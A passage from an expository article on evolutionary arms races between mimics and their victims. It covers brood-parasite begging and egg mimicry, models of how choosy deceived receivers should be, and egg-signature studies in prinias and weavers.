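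| Parasite | Host | Chicks whose mouth colours the model assigned to the host | Average share of calls assigned to the host | Begging movements in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin-tailed whydah | Common waxbill | 12 of 17 | 88% (5 chicks) | Head and tongue still |
| Broad-tailed paradise whydah | Orange-winged pytilia | 1 of 1 | 85% (2 chicks) | Head shakes from side to side, tongue extended |
| Purple indigobird | Jameson's firefinch | 4 of 5 | 95% (2 chicks) | Head rotates, wings still |

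In a separate comparison of mouth patterns, each of the three parasites matched its own host most closely out of the ten species. The probability of this happening by chance would be one in a thousand. Some of the samples are very small, and the team relied on 12 human volunteers to judge the movements. But each parasite's colours, patterns and calls all match the same host, which would be unlikely if the resemblance were accidental.

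Researchers had moved three of the whydahs into the nests of blue waxbills, which aren't their usual host. Their calls still resembled those of common waxbills, so the call seems to be largely inherited rather than learned from the chicks or parents around them.

The copies aren't exact. Pin-tailed whydahs have larger spots near the tip of the bill than common waxbills do, and while begging they wave one wing, always on the side their open mouth is facing. Both features might attract more attention from the parents. But the purple indigobird has some spots that are smaller than its host's, so the parasites don't exaggerate every feature.

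### One host or many?

A chick that closely imitates one species may do poorly in another's nest, while a stimulus that many parents respond to would suit a parasite with many hosts. Tanaka and Ueda's *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds* (2005) draws a related distinction between parasites that use the signals between a host and its own young and parasites that provoke a response with a signal the host's young don't use.

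The shiny cowbird, which has more than 100 hosts, seems to do the latter. Its begging call is a trill of repeated syllables, unlike the simple "chip" of a house wren chick, one of its common hosts. Gloag and Kacelnik, in *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, played both calls at the same rate and loudness. Blair reports that they also played the trill to great tits, European birds that had never encountered a cowbird, and the tits responded more to it than to the calls of their own chicks. An imitation of one host's chicks would be unlikely to have this effect on an unrelated species, so the cowbird's call can work without mimicry. The trill may be effective because each call contains many syllables.

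The table shows how far such effects extend in other playback experiments, including results described by Davies, Blair and Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*.

| Calls played | Parents that heard them | Do these parents raise the parasite in the wild? | Effect on feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cuckoo | Reed warbler | Often | Increase |
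| Common cuckoo | Red-winged blackbird, an American species | No | Increase, and more than with brown-headed cowbird calls |
| Common cuckoo | Barn swallow in China | Rarely | Decrease |
| Shiny cowbird | House wren | Often | Increase |
| Shiny cowbird | Great tit | No | Increase |
| Shiny cowbird | Baywing | Yes | No increase |
| Screaming cowbird | Baywing | Yes, as its specialised host | Increase |

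The blackbirds and great tits had no history with the parasite whose calls they heard, so their response suggests that many songbirds tend to bring more food when they hear rapid or repetitive begging. Baywings, however, responded to the calls of the screaming cowbird, which sounds more like a baywing chick. They seem to need a close imitation, not just rapid or repetitive begging.

Tian and colleagues fixed a speaker near swallow nests in northeastern China and counted feeding visits during an hour of silence, swallow chicks' calls or cuckoo calls. Males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Females fed less often only when the recorded cuckoos had been raised by Oriental reed warblers, the main local host. Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's call suits its usual hosts but not every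 species.

That may be right, but swallow chicks' calls didn't consistently increase feeding either, so these swallows may respond poorly to any extra begging played from a speaker. The cuckoo recordings were also somewhat quieter than the swallow recordings. The team had recordings of only one cuckoo chick raised by swallows, and it was older than the others. The experiment is good evidence that cuckoo calls don't stimulate every parent, but weaker evidence that they put swallows off.

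A parasite can also combine a general stimulus with some adjustment to its host. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared common cuckoos raised by reed warblers, great reed warblers, dunnocks and meadow pipits. The hosts' own chicks had differently structured call notes, but the structure of the cuckoos' notes did not vary with the host. According to Blair, however, cuckoos adjust their calling rate to slightly exceed that of the host's brood. Joah Madden and Davies reported in 2006 that cuckoos raised by different hosts develop different calls through experience, and that this difference increases feeding. The 2003 and 2006 findings could both be right, because chicks could learn a more effective rhythm without changing the notes.

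Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, goes further and changes the notes themselves. Newly hatched chicks sound like superb fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved some chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, they altered the length and pitch range of their calls until they sounded much like young thornbills. Blair describes how chicks can do this by trying several kinds of call and adjusting their use of each according to how well it brings food. A close resemblance to one host can therefore come from generations of selection by that host, or develop within a few weeks if the parents reward the right sounds.

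Not every resemblance serves to get more food. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*, studied an African cuckoo whose hosts, babblers, live in cooperative groups and feed it for several weeks after it leaves the nest. They compared the calls it gives while being fed with those it gives between feeds. For cuckoos raised by brown babblers, the main host in West Africa, a statistical model classified 91% of the calls between feeds as those of young brown babblers. The feeding calls were much the same whatever the host, and the model classified most of them as those of another babbler species.

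If the imitation served mainly to get food, it should also have appeared in the feeding calls. Redondo and colleagues suggest instead that it helps the young cuckoo be accepted by the group, and they saw babblers attack some fledgling cuckoos. But the analysis treated each call as a separate observation, although many came from the same bird, so the evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests. Playing the two kinds of call to babbler groups would show whether the closer imitation reduces aggression or increases feeding.

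## Why do the deceived keep responding?

A receiver could avoid every mimic by ignoring the signal, but a male bee that did so would never mate, and a warbler would never raise a chick. A receiver can instead be stricter about which signals it accepts. Whether this benefits it depends on how harmful it is to accept a mimic or reject a genuine signal, and how often it would make each error.

### When a warning is worth ignoring

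The simplest case is a predator that can't tell a harmless mimic from its dangerous model at all. Let p be the share of mimics among the animals that look like this, b the value of a meal and c the harm from attacking a real model. Leaving the animal alone gains nothing and costs nothing. An attack brings b with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p, so on average attacking pays only if

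p × b > (1 − p) × c

Equivalently, p must exceed c / (b + c). If a meal provides 1 unit of benefit and a sting does 9 units of harm, attacking is worthwhile only when more than 90% of the animals are mimics. Suppose 80% are. Ten attacks then bring eight meals and two stings, a gain of 8 against a loss of 18. A bird that leaves all these animals alone is wrong four times out of five, but it still does better than one that attacks.

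Whether attacking is worthwhile depends on p, the share of harmless animals among those the predator can't tell apart. In Harper and Pfennig's records from southern North Carolina, there were 0.4 coral snakes for every scarlet kingsnake, so about 71% of these ringed snakes were harmless. If the proportion in the field was similar, attacking them indiscriminately would benefit a predator only if the harm from a coral snake was less than two and a half times the benefit of a meal. The harm is presumably far greater. But a ringed snake with the wrong proportions of red and black is almost certainly a kingsnake, so p is close to 1 for these poor copies, which were the ones predators attacked.

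For a male looking for a mate, the signal indicates a possible benefit, so the calculation is reversed. If he gains v from a mating and loses k by responding to a mimic, he should respond as long as mimics make up less than v / (v + k) of the senders. If a male bee gains 99 times as much from a mating as he loses on a flower, he should keep responding until 99% of the apparent females are flowers.

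A male firefly that approaches a predatory mimic dies only if she catches him. Suppose a surviving male can expect two more matings, and a mimic catches one in ten of the males that approach her. Approaching a mimic then loses him a fifth of a mating on average, so he does better by following an answer unless more than about 83% of answers are false. If mimics caught a smaller share of males, that threshold would be higher.

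### Choosing an acceptance threshold

Most receivers can tell mimics from models to some extent, so they have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled this choice for a male who judges females by a single varying cue, such as the proportions of a scent. Females' cues follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mimics' cues follow a curve of the same width with a mean of x, so a smaller x means a better copy. The male accepts anything within a distance y of the female mean. If F(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t, his chances of accepting a female (p₁) and a mimic (p₂) are

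p₁ = F(y) − F(−y)

p₂ = F(y − x) − F(−y − x)

He wrongly rejects a female (a false negative) with probability q₁ = 1 − p₁ and correctly rejects a mimic with probability q₂ = 1 − p₂.

If the copy is fairly poor (x = 3), a male with a threshold of 1.96 accepts 95% of females and about 15% of mimics. If he tightens the threshold to 1, he accepts only 2% of mimics but also only 68% of females. For every 100 of each he meets, he avoids 13 more mimics but loses 27 more females. At x = 0 the two curves coincide, so no threshold can separate mimics from females.

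To weigh the errors against each other, Lehtonen and Whitehead measured everything the male does in units of what he spends on one real mating. Responding to a mimic costs r₂, and rejecting either a female or a mimic costs r₃. If mimics make up a share α of those he meets, his average expenditure per encounter is

r = (1 − α)p₁ + αr₂p₂ + (1 − α)r₃q₁ + αr₃q₂

and his fitness is proportional to

w = (1 − α)p₁ / r

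This is the number of real matings a male gets relative to the effort he puts in. A male who met only females and accepted them all would score 1.

The table applies the equations to a lenient male (y = 1.96) and a strict one (y = 1). Half of those they meet are mimics, responding to a mimic costs 90% as much as a real mating, and each rejection costs 10% as much. Lehtonen and Whitehead used these costs and this share of mimics in one set of their calculations.

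| Distance between female and mimic means (x) | Mimics the lenient male accepts | Mimics the strict male accepts | Lenient male's fitness | Strict male's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 83% | 48% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 95% | 68% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Strictness helps slightly when the copy is poor but becomes a handicap once the copy is good. At x = 0, a stricter male rejects females and mimics in equal proportion, so half of those he accepts are still mimics, and he has turned away more females.

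### How mimics win the race

In the model, the mimic's accuracy and the male's threshold evolve together, each in whatever direction raises fitness. A mimic gains fitness by deceiving males, but it also has some fitness without mimicry, because its ancestors must have survived without it. Accurate mimicry may also reduce the mimic's fitness, with the greatest reduction for a perfect copy.

The usual result was accurate mimicry and males that rejected few females. Where deception did the males significant harm, they first became choosier, and the mimics became more accurate in response. Eventually the males couldn't reject many mimics without rejecting many females too, so selection made them less choosy again. Lehtonen and Whitehead describe this as the receivers "giving up". Where deception did the males very little harm, they never became choosy, so the mimics were under little pressure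 to improve.

When mimicry reduced the mimic's fitness only slightly, it succeeded even if being deceived greatly reduced the victim's fitness. It failed when both losses were large. When the losses were intermediate, the result depended on the starting point, because a mimic that already resembled the female closely enough gained from further improvement, while a poorer one did better by giving up mimicry.

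Predatory fireflies probably started with an advantage of this kind, because they already flashed to attract mates and are closely related to their prey. Orchids also needed only small changes to the hydrocarbons in their wax. Scent is the most common means of sexual deception, and Lehtonen and Whitehead suggest this is partly because chemical copies take few resources to make. But the resources needed to make these signals are mostly unmeasured, and scent may be most common simply because so many insects use it to find mates.

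The number of mimics affected how choosy the males became along the way, but not where the process ended. In the predator's break-even formula, the share of mimics decides the outcome because a predator can refuse a whole class of prey and eat something else. The male in the model has no other way to reproduce, so if he can't tell females from mimics, he does best by accepting them all, however many are mimics.

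Imperfect mimics and moderately choosy males could persist together when mimicry was a burden on the mimic but the mimic had few other ways to survive or reproduce. The burden kept the copy from becoming perfect, but the mimic couldn't do without it. Lehtonen and Whitehead expect this mainly where the imitation relies on sight or touch. They also discuss the daisy *Gorteria diffusa*, some forms of which have raised dark spots that male flies try to mate with. The males vary in how they respond and seem to learn to tell the spots from females. The daisy might be at an intermediate stage, with a copy not yet accurate enough for the males to stop trying to tell the difference.

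### What the model leaves out

The males' threshold is the same distance above and below the female mean, which exaggerates how many females a male must reject to avoid mimics. With mimics at x = 3, a male who accepted everything below 1.5 would accept 93% of females and 7% of mimics. A male with the model's two-sided threshold of 1.5 would accept the same share of mimics but only 87% of females. A symmetrical threshold also poorly describes receivers that respond to exaggerated signals, such as the wasps that visit orchids with up to 100 times a female's scent. Neither kind of threshold helps against a perfect copy.

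The model also limits the harm from being deceived to that of one real mating, which is far too low for a male that a firefly eats. Raising the limit wouldn't make it useful for males to be stricter against a perfect copy, because they would still reject females and mimics in equal proportion. A higher limit could matter earlier in the evolutionary race, when choosier males might prevent a harmful imitation from evolving.

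Females' signals can't change in the model. In reality, females might evolve signals that mimics don't yet copy, and males might evolve to prefer them. Lehtonen and Whitehead consider this a possible escape from exploitation.

Treating the male's choice as all-or-nothing also leaves out other defences. Fireflies in Mexico approach doubtful answers slowly, and many insects learn to avoid a flower or a place after one mistake. These habits limit the harm from deception without requiring the male to reject females at first sight. But it isn't clear that they evolved as defences. For example, a male bee that avoids a scent after mating may be avoiding a female that has already mated.

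### A break-even point for reed warblers

Birds face a similar trade-off when rejecting eggs, and researchers have measured some of the losses. A reed warbler that tries to remove a cuckoo's egg may throw out one of its own. Davies describes calculating with Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik when it is worth trying to remove a cuckoo's egg that resembles the host's.

An unparasitised nest has four warbler eggs. A cuckoo replaces one with its own, and if the cuckoo's egg hatches, the warblers lose the other three. Warblers that try to reject the cuckoo's egg choose the wrong egg 30% of the time and save nothing. The other 70% of the time they remove it but break an average of half an egg of their own, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject the cuckoo's egg therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs, compared with none for accepting it.

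The calculation assumes that rejecters also make mistakes in 30% of nests without a cuckoo's egg, losing 1.2 eggs each time. They are left with about 3.6 eggs on average, 0.4 fewer than warblers that leave every egg alone. If cuckoos parasitise a share f of nests, rejecting pays when

1.75 × f > 0.4 × (1 − f)

which gives a break-even point of about 19%. Across Britain cuckoos parasitised about 6% of reed warbler nests, and at the fenland study sites the figure was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The warblers accepted 97% of the model eggs that resembled their own and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, which was usually the better choice at these rates.

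The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the warblers chose wrongly only 10% of the time in both kinds of nest, the break-even point would fall to about 5%, and rejecting eggs would benefit the warblers at the British average. A cuckoo egg that looks more like a warbler's is therefore safer, both because it is harder to find and because searching for it puts the host's own eggs at greater risk.

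A receiver can vary its threshold. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56% of the model eggs that resembled their own. They should have rejected all of these eggs if a cuckoo at the nest always meant parasitism, but cuckoos sometimes visit without laying.

Earlier experience can also narrow the threshold. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in American robins in Illinois. The researchers put a model egg in each nest, painted like either a cowbird's egg or a robin's. A day later they removed any model that remained and added a deep blue egg, a type that robins reject about half the time. Robins rejected it in 18 of 23 nests after the cowbird-like egg, but in only 9 of 20 after the robin-like one.

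Xu and colleagues then built a model in which hosts became stricter after discarding any egg, including one of their own. The more the hosts learned, the stricter their inherited thresholds became, so learning didn't replace evolved discrimination. More learning also led the parasite's eggs to resemble the hosts' eggs more closely.

### When learning makes things worse

Hosts can learn to recognise eggs, yet few learn to recognise chicks, even though a cuckoo chick looks nothing like a young warbler. In 1993 Arnon Lotem of Tel Aviv University proposed that learning to recognise chicks would do more harm than good. As Davies explains, a host that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch may learn a cuckoo's egg along with its own. It will then accept both kinds in future. A common cuckoo chick, however, is alone in the nest within hours of hatching. A host that learned what its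 chicks look like from this first brood would know only the cuckoo, and would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

A simplified calculation shows how serious this is. Compare a host that accepts every chick with one that learns from its first brood. Cuckoos take over a share f of nests each year, and a brood of the host's own young is worth 1. In any later year, there are only two situations in which the learner does better or worse than the other host:

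- It raised a cuckoo first and now has its own young. The probability of this is f × (1 − f), and it loses 1 by rejecting them.
- It raised its own young first and now has a cuckoo. The probability is (1 − f) × f, and it gains some amount s by rejecting the cuckoo.

The two probabilities are equal, so learning benefits the host only if s is greater than 1, however common cuckoos are. But the cuckoo has already destroyed the host's brood by the time the host can reject it. Rejecting it then saves the host some work and may leave time to nest again, which is unlikely to be worth more than a complete brood.

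If the parasite grows up beside the host's young, a host parasitised in its first year learns to accept both kinds of chick. This leaves it no worse off than a host that accepts every chick, while a host that learns to accept only its own can save some of its later broods. Lotem's argument therefore predicts chick recognition mainly in hosts whose young share the nest with the parasite. African grassfinches fit this prediction, since they give less food to chicks with the wrong mouth markings. But Lawes and Marthews (2003) note in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts* that hosts whose young share the nest with a parasite generally don't reject its chicks, so Lotem's argument can't be the whole explanation.

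American coots, which lay eggs in one another's nests, provide direct evidence that parents can learn to recognise the wrong chicks as their own. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh*, Dai Shizuka and Bruce Lyon hatched coot eggs in incubators and controlled which chicks the parents received first. The parents favoured the first chicks and those chicks' later siblings, whether or not the chicks were their own. When the first chicks were unrelated, the parents drove off their own young.

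Coots usually avoid this mistake because they learn again every year from the first chicks to hatch. The parents' own eggs hatch first, since other coots add theirs only to nests that already contain eggs. Cuckoo hosts can't rely on this rule because the cuckoo usually hatches before their own young.

Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that a host with an inborn idea of what its chicks should look like would avoid the problem. Grim adds that inexperienced hosts of many species reject foreign eggs, and that a female's age typically has no effect on rejection. The evidence on experience is mixed, since *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that older hosts discriminate where inexperienced ones don't. A few hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, so whatever prevents most hosts from doing so can be overcome. Grim thinks a more general explanation is that most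 hosts seldom meet a cuckoo chick.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

Even where stricter receivers would do better, selection may favour them only weakly. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that a lineage under strong selection can out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, but the fox only misses a meal if it loses, so rabbits should be under stronger selection to run faster, other things being equal.

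In most of the cases here, the principle favours the mimic. A hoverfly that fails to deceive a bird may die, whereas a deceived bird misses a meal. A cuckoo chick starves if its hosts stop feeding it, while the hosts may breed again. Predatory fireflies are the exception, because the deceived male may die.

Dawkins introduced an opposing consideration, the rare-enemy effect, in his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*. If few members of a species ever meet an enemy, a defence against it makes little difference to their average success. At a parasitism rate of 6%, 94 of every 100 reed warbler nests contain no cuckoo egg, but every adult cuckoo was raised by hosts that accepted it. The same effect could favour the predatory firefly if most males never meet her.

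*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) tests the two principles against each other mathematically. In its first model, an animal's fitness is proportional to its lifespan. The strength of selection on prey is then proportional to the share of their deaths caused by the predator, and the strength of selection on predators to the share of their deaths caused by failed hunting. If mimics cause 5% of deaths among male fireflies, and 20% of the mimics' deaths result from catching too few males, selection is four times as strong on the mimics, even though each failed encounter harms a mimic much less than it harms a male.

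In a second model, predators and prey evolved different running speeds. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, predators could become so fast that nearly every attack succeeded. Prey never became fast enough to escape nearly every attack, because predators that nearly always failed came under strong selection to improve. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds only if other things are equal, and they usually aren't. They modelled neither mimicry nor the drawbacks of running faster, but they expect relative numbers to matter in mimicry and parasitism too.

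Rarity protects an enemy only if the defence against it has some drawback. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, found that a defence with no drawback should spread even against a rare parasite, whereas one that harms the host when the parasite is absent spreads only when the parasite is common enough. Throwing out one's own eggs by mistake is such a harm, so the rare-enemy effect depends partly on false negatives.

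An earlier defence can also weaken selection for a later one by making the enemy rarer. If cuckoos lay in 10% of nests and hosts remove 70% of the eggs, cuckoo chicks hatch in only 3% of nests, so there is little selection for recognising them. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, therefore predicted that chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that can't tell the parasite's eggs from their own. In Britton's model, with values suited to reed warblers, egg rejection prevented chick rejection from evolving. With values for Australian fairy-wrens, chick rejection prevented egg rejection from evolving, because the long breeding season gives a pair that deserts a cuckoo chick a good chance of raising another brood.

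This can't explain the dunnock, which accepts the cuckoo's eggs and then feeds the chick. Its own eggs are plain turquoise, while the cuckoo's are pale brown and spotted, so it should rarely mistake one for the other. According to Davies, the dunnock is one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, and cuckoos parasitise it about as often as they parasitise hosts that reject eggs.

### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium?

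The dunnock may not have had time to evolve a defence against the cuckoo's egg. Under this explanation, called evolutionary lag, a host that rejected the egg would do better, but the necessary genetic variation hasn't appeared or selection hasn't yet spread it. The alternative, called equilibrium, is that accepting the egg is already the best available response because rejection would do the host more harm than good.

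Brown-headed cowbirds provide some of the best evidence for lag. As people cleared forests over the past two centuries, cowbirds spread through North America and met many new hosts. Davies cites a study by Hosoi and Rothstein that compared long-standing hosts in grassland and scrub with newer ones in forests. The old hosts rejected cowbird eggs more often, even after the researchers allowed for how many young each host lost to a cowbird. Old hosts that lost more young also rejected more eggs, but the new hosts showed no such relationship, as expected if they hadn't yet had time to adapt.

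The equilibrium explanation is more convincing where rejection is difficult. Some small-billed birds can't remove a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they can only reject it by abandoning the nest. They do better to stay if they would probably raise some of their own young beside the cowbird and have little chance of nesting successfully elsewhere.

Defences can also become less useful as they spread. In a model by Takasu and colleagues, which Davies describes, the spread of egg rejection among hosts reduced the number of cuckoos. Parasitism could then become too rare for rejection to benefit hosts, leaving a stable mixture of hosts that accept cuckoo eggs and others that reject them.

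Some patterns fit both lag and equilibrium. In experiments, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected fewer than about a quarter of eggs unlike their own, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Fewer cowbird hosts than cuckoo hosts rejected eggs at intermediate rates. Lag could explain this because many cowbird hosts are new, and because heavy parasitism makes rejection spread quickly once it appears. But Takasu showed that equilibrium could produce a similar split. A parasite with many hosts becomes less common as some of them evolve rejection, which removes the pressure on the others to evolve it.

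A change in a host's behaviour isn't enough to tell the explanations apart either. At Wicken Fen in England, parasitism of reed warblers fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change and thinks individual birds probably adjusted to the risk. A rise in rejection after a parasite arrives could be the same kind of adjustment, so it wouldn't by itself show that the host had been lagging.

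A better test would compare the success of individuals that accept with those that reject under the same conditions. If those that reject raise more young over their lives, but most of the population still accepts, the population is lagging. If they do no better once losses from mistakes are included, the population may be at equilibrium. Comparing old and new hosts provides a second test. If hosts are lagging, acceptance should decline the longer they have been exposed, even when they stand to lose the same amount.

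Researchers could do the same with the males that orchids deceive, by measuring whether males that are stricter about what they try to mate with leave more offspring where orchids are common. If they do, the insects' evolution is lagging behind the orchids'. If stricter males lose as much by passing over real females as they gain by avoiding flowers, the insects are probably at or near an equilibrium like the one in Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, and more time would not make them harder to deceive.

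## What have arms races with mimics produced?

Some victims of mimicry have become harder to deceive, though many show no obvious defence. The evidence is clearest for birds that raise the young of parasitic species, because collectors have kept eggs from different decades and researchers can move eggs between nests to test which ones hosts accept. Some hosts have evolved eggs that are hard to mimic, and a few reject the parasite's chick instead of its egg. Parasites have responded by specialising on particular hosts, and some have split into separate species. In theory, warning signals can also evolve away from their mimics, but there is little evidence that this happens in nature.

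### Eggs that work like signatures

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, may lay the most varied eggs of any bird. They range from white and blue to olive green and brick red, with varied markings, but each female always lays the same type. Biologists call her combination of colour and markings a signature. The cuckoo finch, a brood parasite, lays eggs that mimic the prinia's in prinia nests, and they come in a similar range of colours.

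Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, report that cuckoo finches tried to parasitise at least 19% of prinia nests at a site in southern Zambia. A cuckoo finch relies on an occasional chance match rather than seeking out nests where the eggs look like her own, and she loses many eggs to rejection. In experiments the same researchers published in 2010, prinias judged foreign eggs mainly by colour, but also by several features of the markings. Real cuckoo finch eggs differed most from prinia eggs in these features, so the prinias were using the most reliable information available.

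In theory, a good signature is consistent within a clutch, differs between females and is complex enough to be hard to reproduce. *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?* credits these criteria to Mary Caswell Stoddard and colleagues. In 2014 they used pattern-recognition software, NaturePatternMatch, to compare hosts of the common cuckoo. The hosts that faced the best forgeries had the most recognisable egg patterns, although a recognisable pattern didn't have to meet all three criteria. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* compared 22 species of Zambian warblers and weavers, and likewise found that the signatures of parasitised species carried more information about which female had laid the egg.

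### Why variety defeats a forger

In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, a male can't tell females from perfect mimics, however strict he is. A prinia has an advantage because she knows what her own eggs look like. A forged egg may look exactly like another prinia's eggs and still look wrong in her nest.

Suppose that hosts lay n distinct types of egg, that each host accepts only her own type, and that parasites choose nests at random. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares of hosts that lay each type, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of parasites that lay each type, a parasite's egg matches the host's with probability

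h₁q₁ + h₂q₂ + … + hₙqₙ

When all n host types are equally common, every h is 1/n. The q's add up to 1, so the probability of a match is 1/n whatever the parasites lay. With six types, five out of six forged eggs fail, even if each is a perfect copy of some host's egg.

Parasites can do better only if some host types are more common than others. If half the hosts lay blue eggs, a parasite that lays blue eggs succeeds half the time. But as blue forgeries spread, hosts with blue eggs lose more young and hosts with rarer egg types leave more descendants, so the blue forgeries become less successful.

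The zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, comes close to this simplified case. Its eggs are blue or white, with speckles or large blotches that are pale or dark. Dark blotches don't occur, so there are six types. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one egg in each of 90 nests with another female's egg. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that were a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that were the same type. A bird threw out its own egg only once. From such experiments, the researchers estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept about 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs and prinias about 35%.

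Prinia eggs vary continuously, without distinct types. A prinia's own eggs differ slightly from one another, so if she tolerates enough difference to accept all of them, she will also accept some foreign eggs. When eggs fall into distinct types with few in between, a host can tolerate more difference without accepting many more foreign eggs. Dixit and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that gave both kinds of population the same total variation. The field evidence is less conclusive, because it compares only four host species, which may differ in other ways.

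Selection acts on individual females, which may explain why prinias haven't evolved distinct egg types too. Where parasites copy only the common types, a female with intermediate eggs may be safest. Her descendants would gradually fill the gaps between types, even if the population as a whole then made more mistakes.

Variety in egg appearance can protect hosts even from very accurate mimics. The African cuckoo imitates the eggs of the fork-tailed drongo extremely closely, including much of their variety, yet *When perfection isn't enough* found that egg signatures still defend the drongo effectively. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* estimated that two European hosts, the brambling and the chaffinch, would reject a cuckoo's egg about half the time even if it were the single best type the cuckoo could lay.

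Hosts may also produce new egg types more easily than parasites do. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* reports that female common cuckoos inherit blue egg colour only from their mothers. In village weavers, an African host, at least two genes inherited from both parents appear to control egg colour, so each generation can produce new combinations.

Hosts can also defend themselves by detecting smaller differences between their own eggs and a parasite's. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* treats this finer discrimination and more variable eggs as alternative defences, and prinias are less sensitive to small differences than some hosts whose eggs vary less.

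### Fifty years of prinia eggs

Spottiswoode and Stevens looked for direct evidence of the arms race by comparing the colours of eggs from different decades, measured as birds would see them. The older eggs, 128 from prinias and 30 from cuckoo finches, were collected by John Colebrook-Robjent between 1969 and 2002, mostly before 1990. The newer ones, 304 from prinias and 58 from cuckoo finches, dated from 2007–2009.

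Egg colours had become much more varied in both species. After the researchers adjusted for the larger recent samples, the colours covered nearly four times as much of the range that birds can see. Olive prinia eggs had become more common, and cuckoo finch eggs had changed from mostly red to mostly blue.

If the parasites were following their hosts, cuckoo finch eggs should have matched the prinia eggs of their own time best, and in colour they did. Older prinia eggs were clearly closer in colour to older cuckoo finch eggs than to recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were only slightly closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs than to older ones, and the difference was significant in only about a quarter of repeated tests with equal sample sizes. The colour match was better in the older period than in the recent one, so the prinias may have been pulling ahead. For markings, some features became better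 matched and others worse.

Neither species laid eggs of average colour. Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that hosts may have moved away from the average to escape forgeries, and that parasites followed them. Once few parasites laid average-coloured eggs, a host that did so would be safe again. Egg colours would then cycle through the same range instead of becoming steadily harder to forge. The speed of the change supports this idea, since eggs that kept diversifying at this rate would soon reach the limits of what birds can see. But a complete cycle would take longer than the 40 years spanned by these eggs.

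Fading with age wouldn't explain the change from red to blue or the changes in the size of markings, and Colebrook-Robjent kept his eggs in a lightproof cabinet. Predators probably weren't responsible either, because most predation on prinia eggs appeared to be by snakes, which hunt mainly by smell and heat. But the study had no unparasitised prinias for comparison, so it can't show directly that cuckoo finches caused the changes.

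Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, later studied the complexity of the markings, which an arms race should change in a predictable direction. Prinias reject eggs whose complexity differs from that of their own, and cuckoo finch eggs are usually simpler. Cuckoo finches should therefore evolve more complex eggs, and prinias should do the same to stay ahead of them. The researchers measured 414 prinia and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. They combined six features, such as the number of markings and how much they varied in size, into a score that best predicted which eggs prinias reject.

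Complexity rose by roughly 16% between the older and the recent eggs, but the parasites' eggs didn't come to match the hosts' noticeably better. A statistical classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs to the right species and 70% of the recent ones. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the parasites evolved towards their hosts while the hosts evolved away from them, which biologists call chase-away evolution.

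The evidence that the parasites changed is stronger than the evidence that the hosts did. The researchers found no significant difference between the two species' rates of change, but this doesn't show that the rates were equal. Their estimates suggest a slower increase in prinias, and a real difference would be hard to detect because the eggs vary so much.

### Weavers without cuckoos

If parasites maintain egg signatures, the signatures should deteriorate once the parasites are gone. People have unintentionally tested this by taking village weavers to islands. In Africa, the diederik cuckoo parasitizes these birds and mimics their eggs. Weavers from West Africa reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than 200 years ago, and weavers from southern Africa reached Mauritius in 1886. Neither island had a parasite that mimicked their eggs.

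In 2005, David Lahti published a comparison of the island birds' eggs with eggs from the regions where their ancestors had lived. On both islands, the egg signatures had become less consistent within a clutch and less distinct from one female to another. These changes had taken about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola.

The loss of the cuckoo is a more convincing explanation for these changes than the small number of founding birds. A few birds carry only part of a population's variety, which could explain why females on the islands laid eggs more like one another's, but wouldn't so easily explain why each female's own eggs became less alike. The same two changes also followed separate introductions from different parts of Africa.

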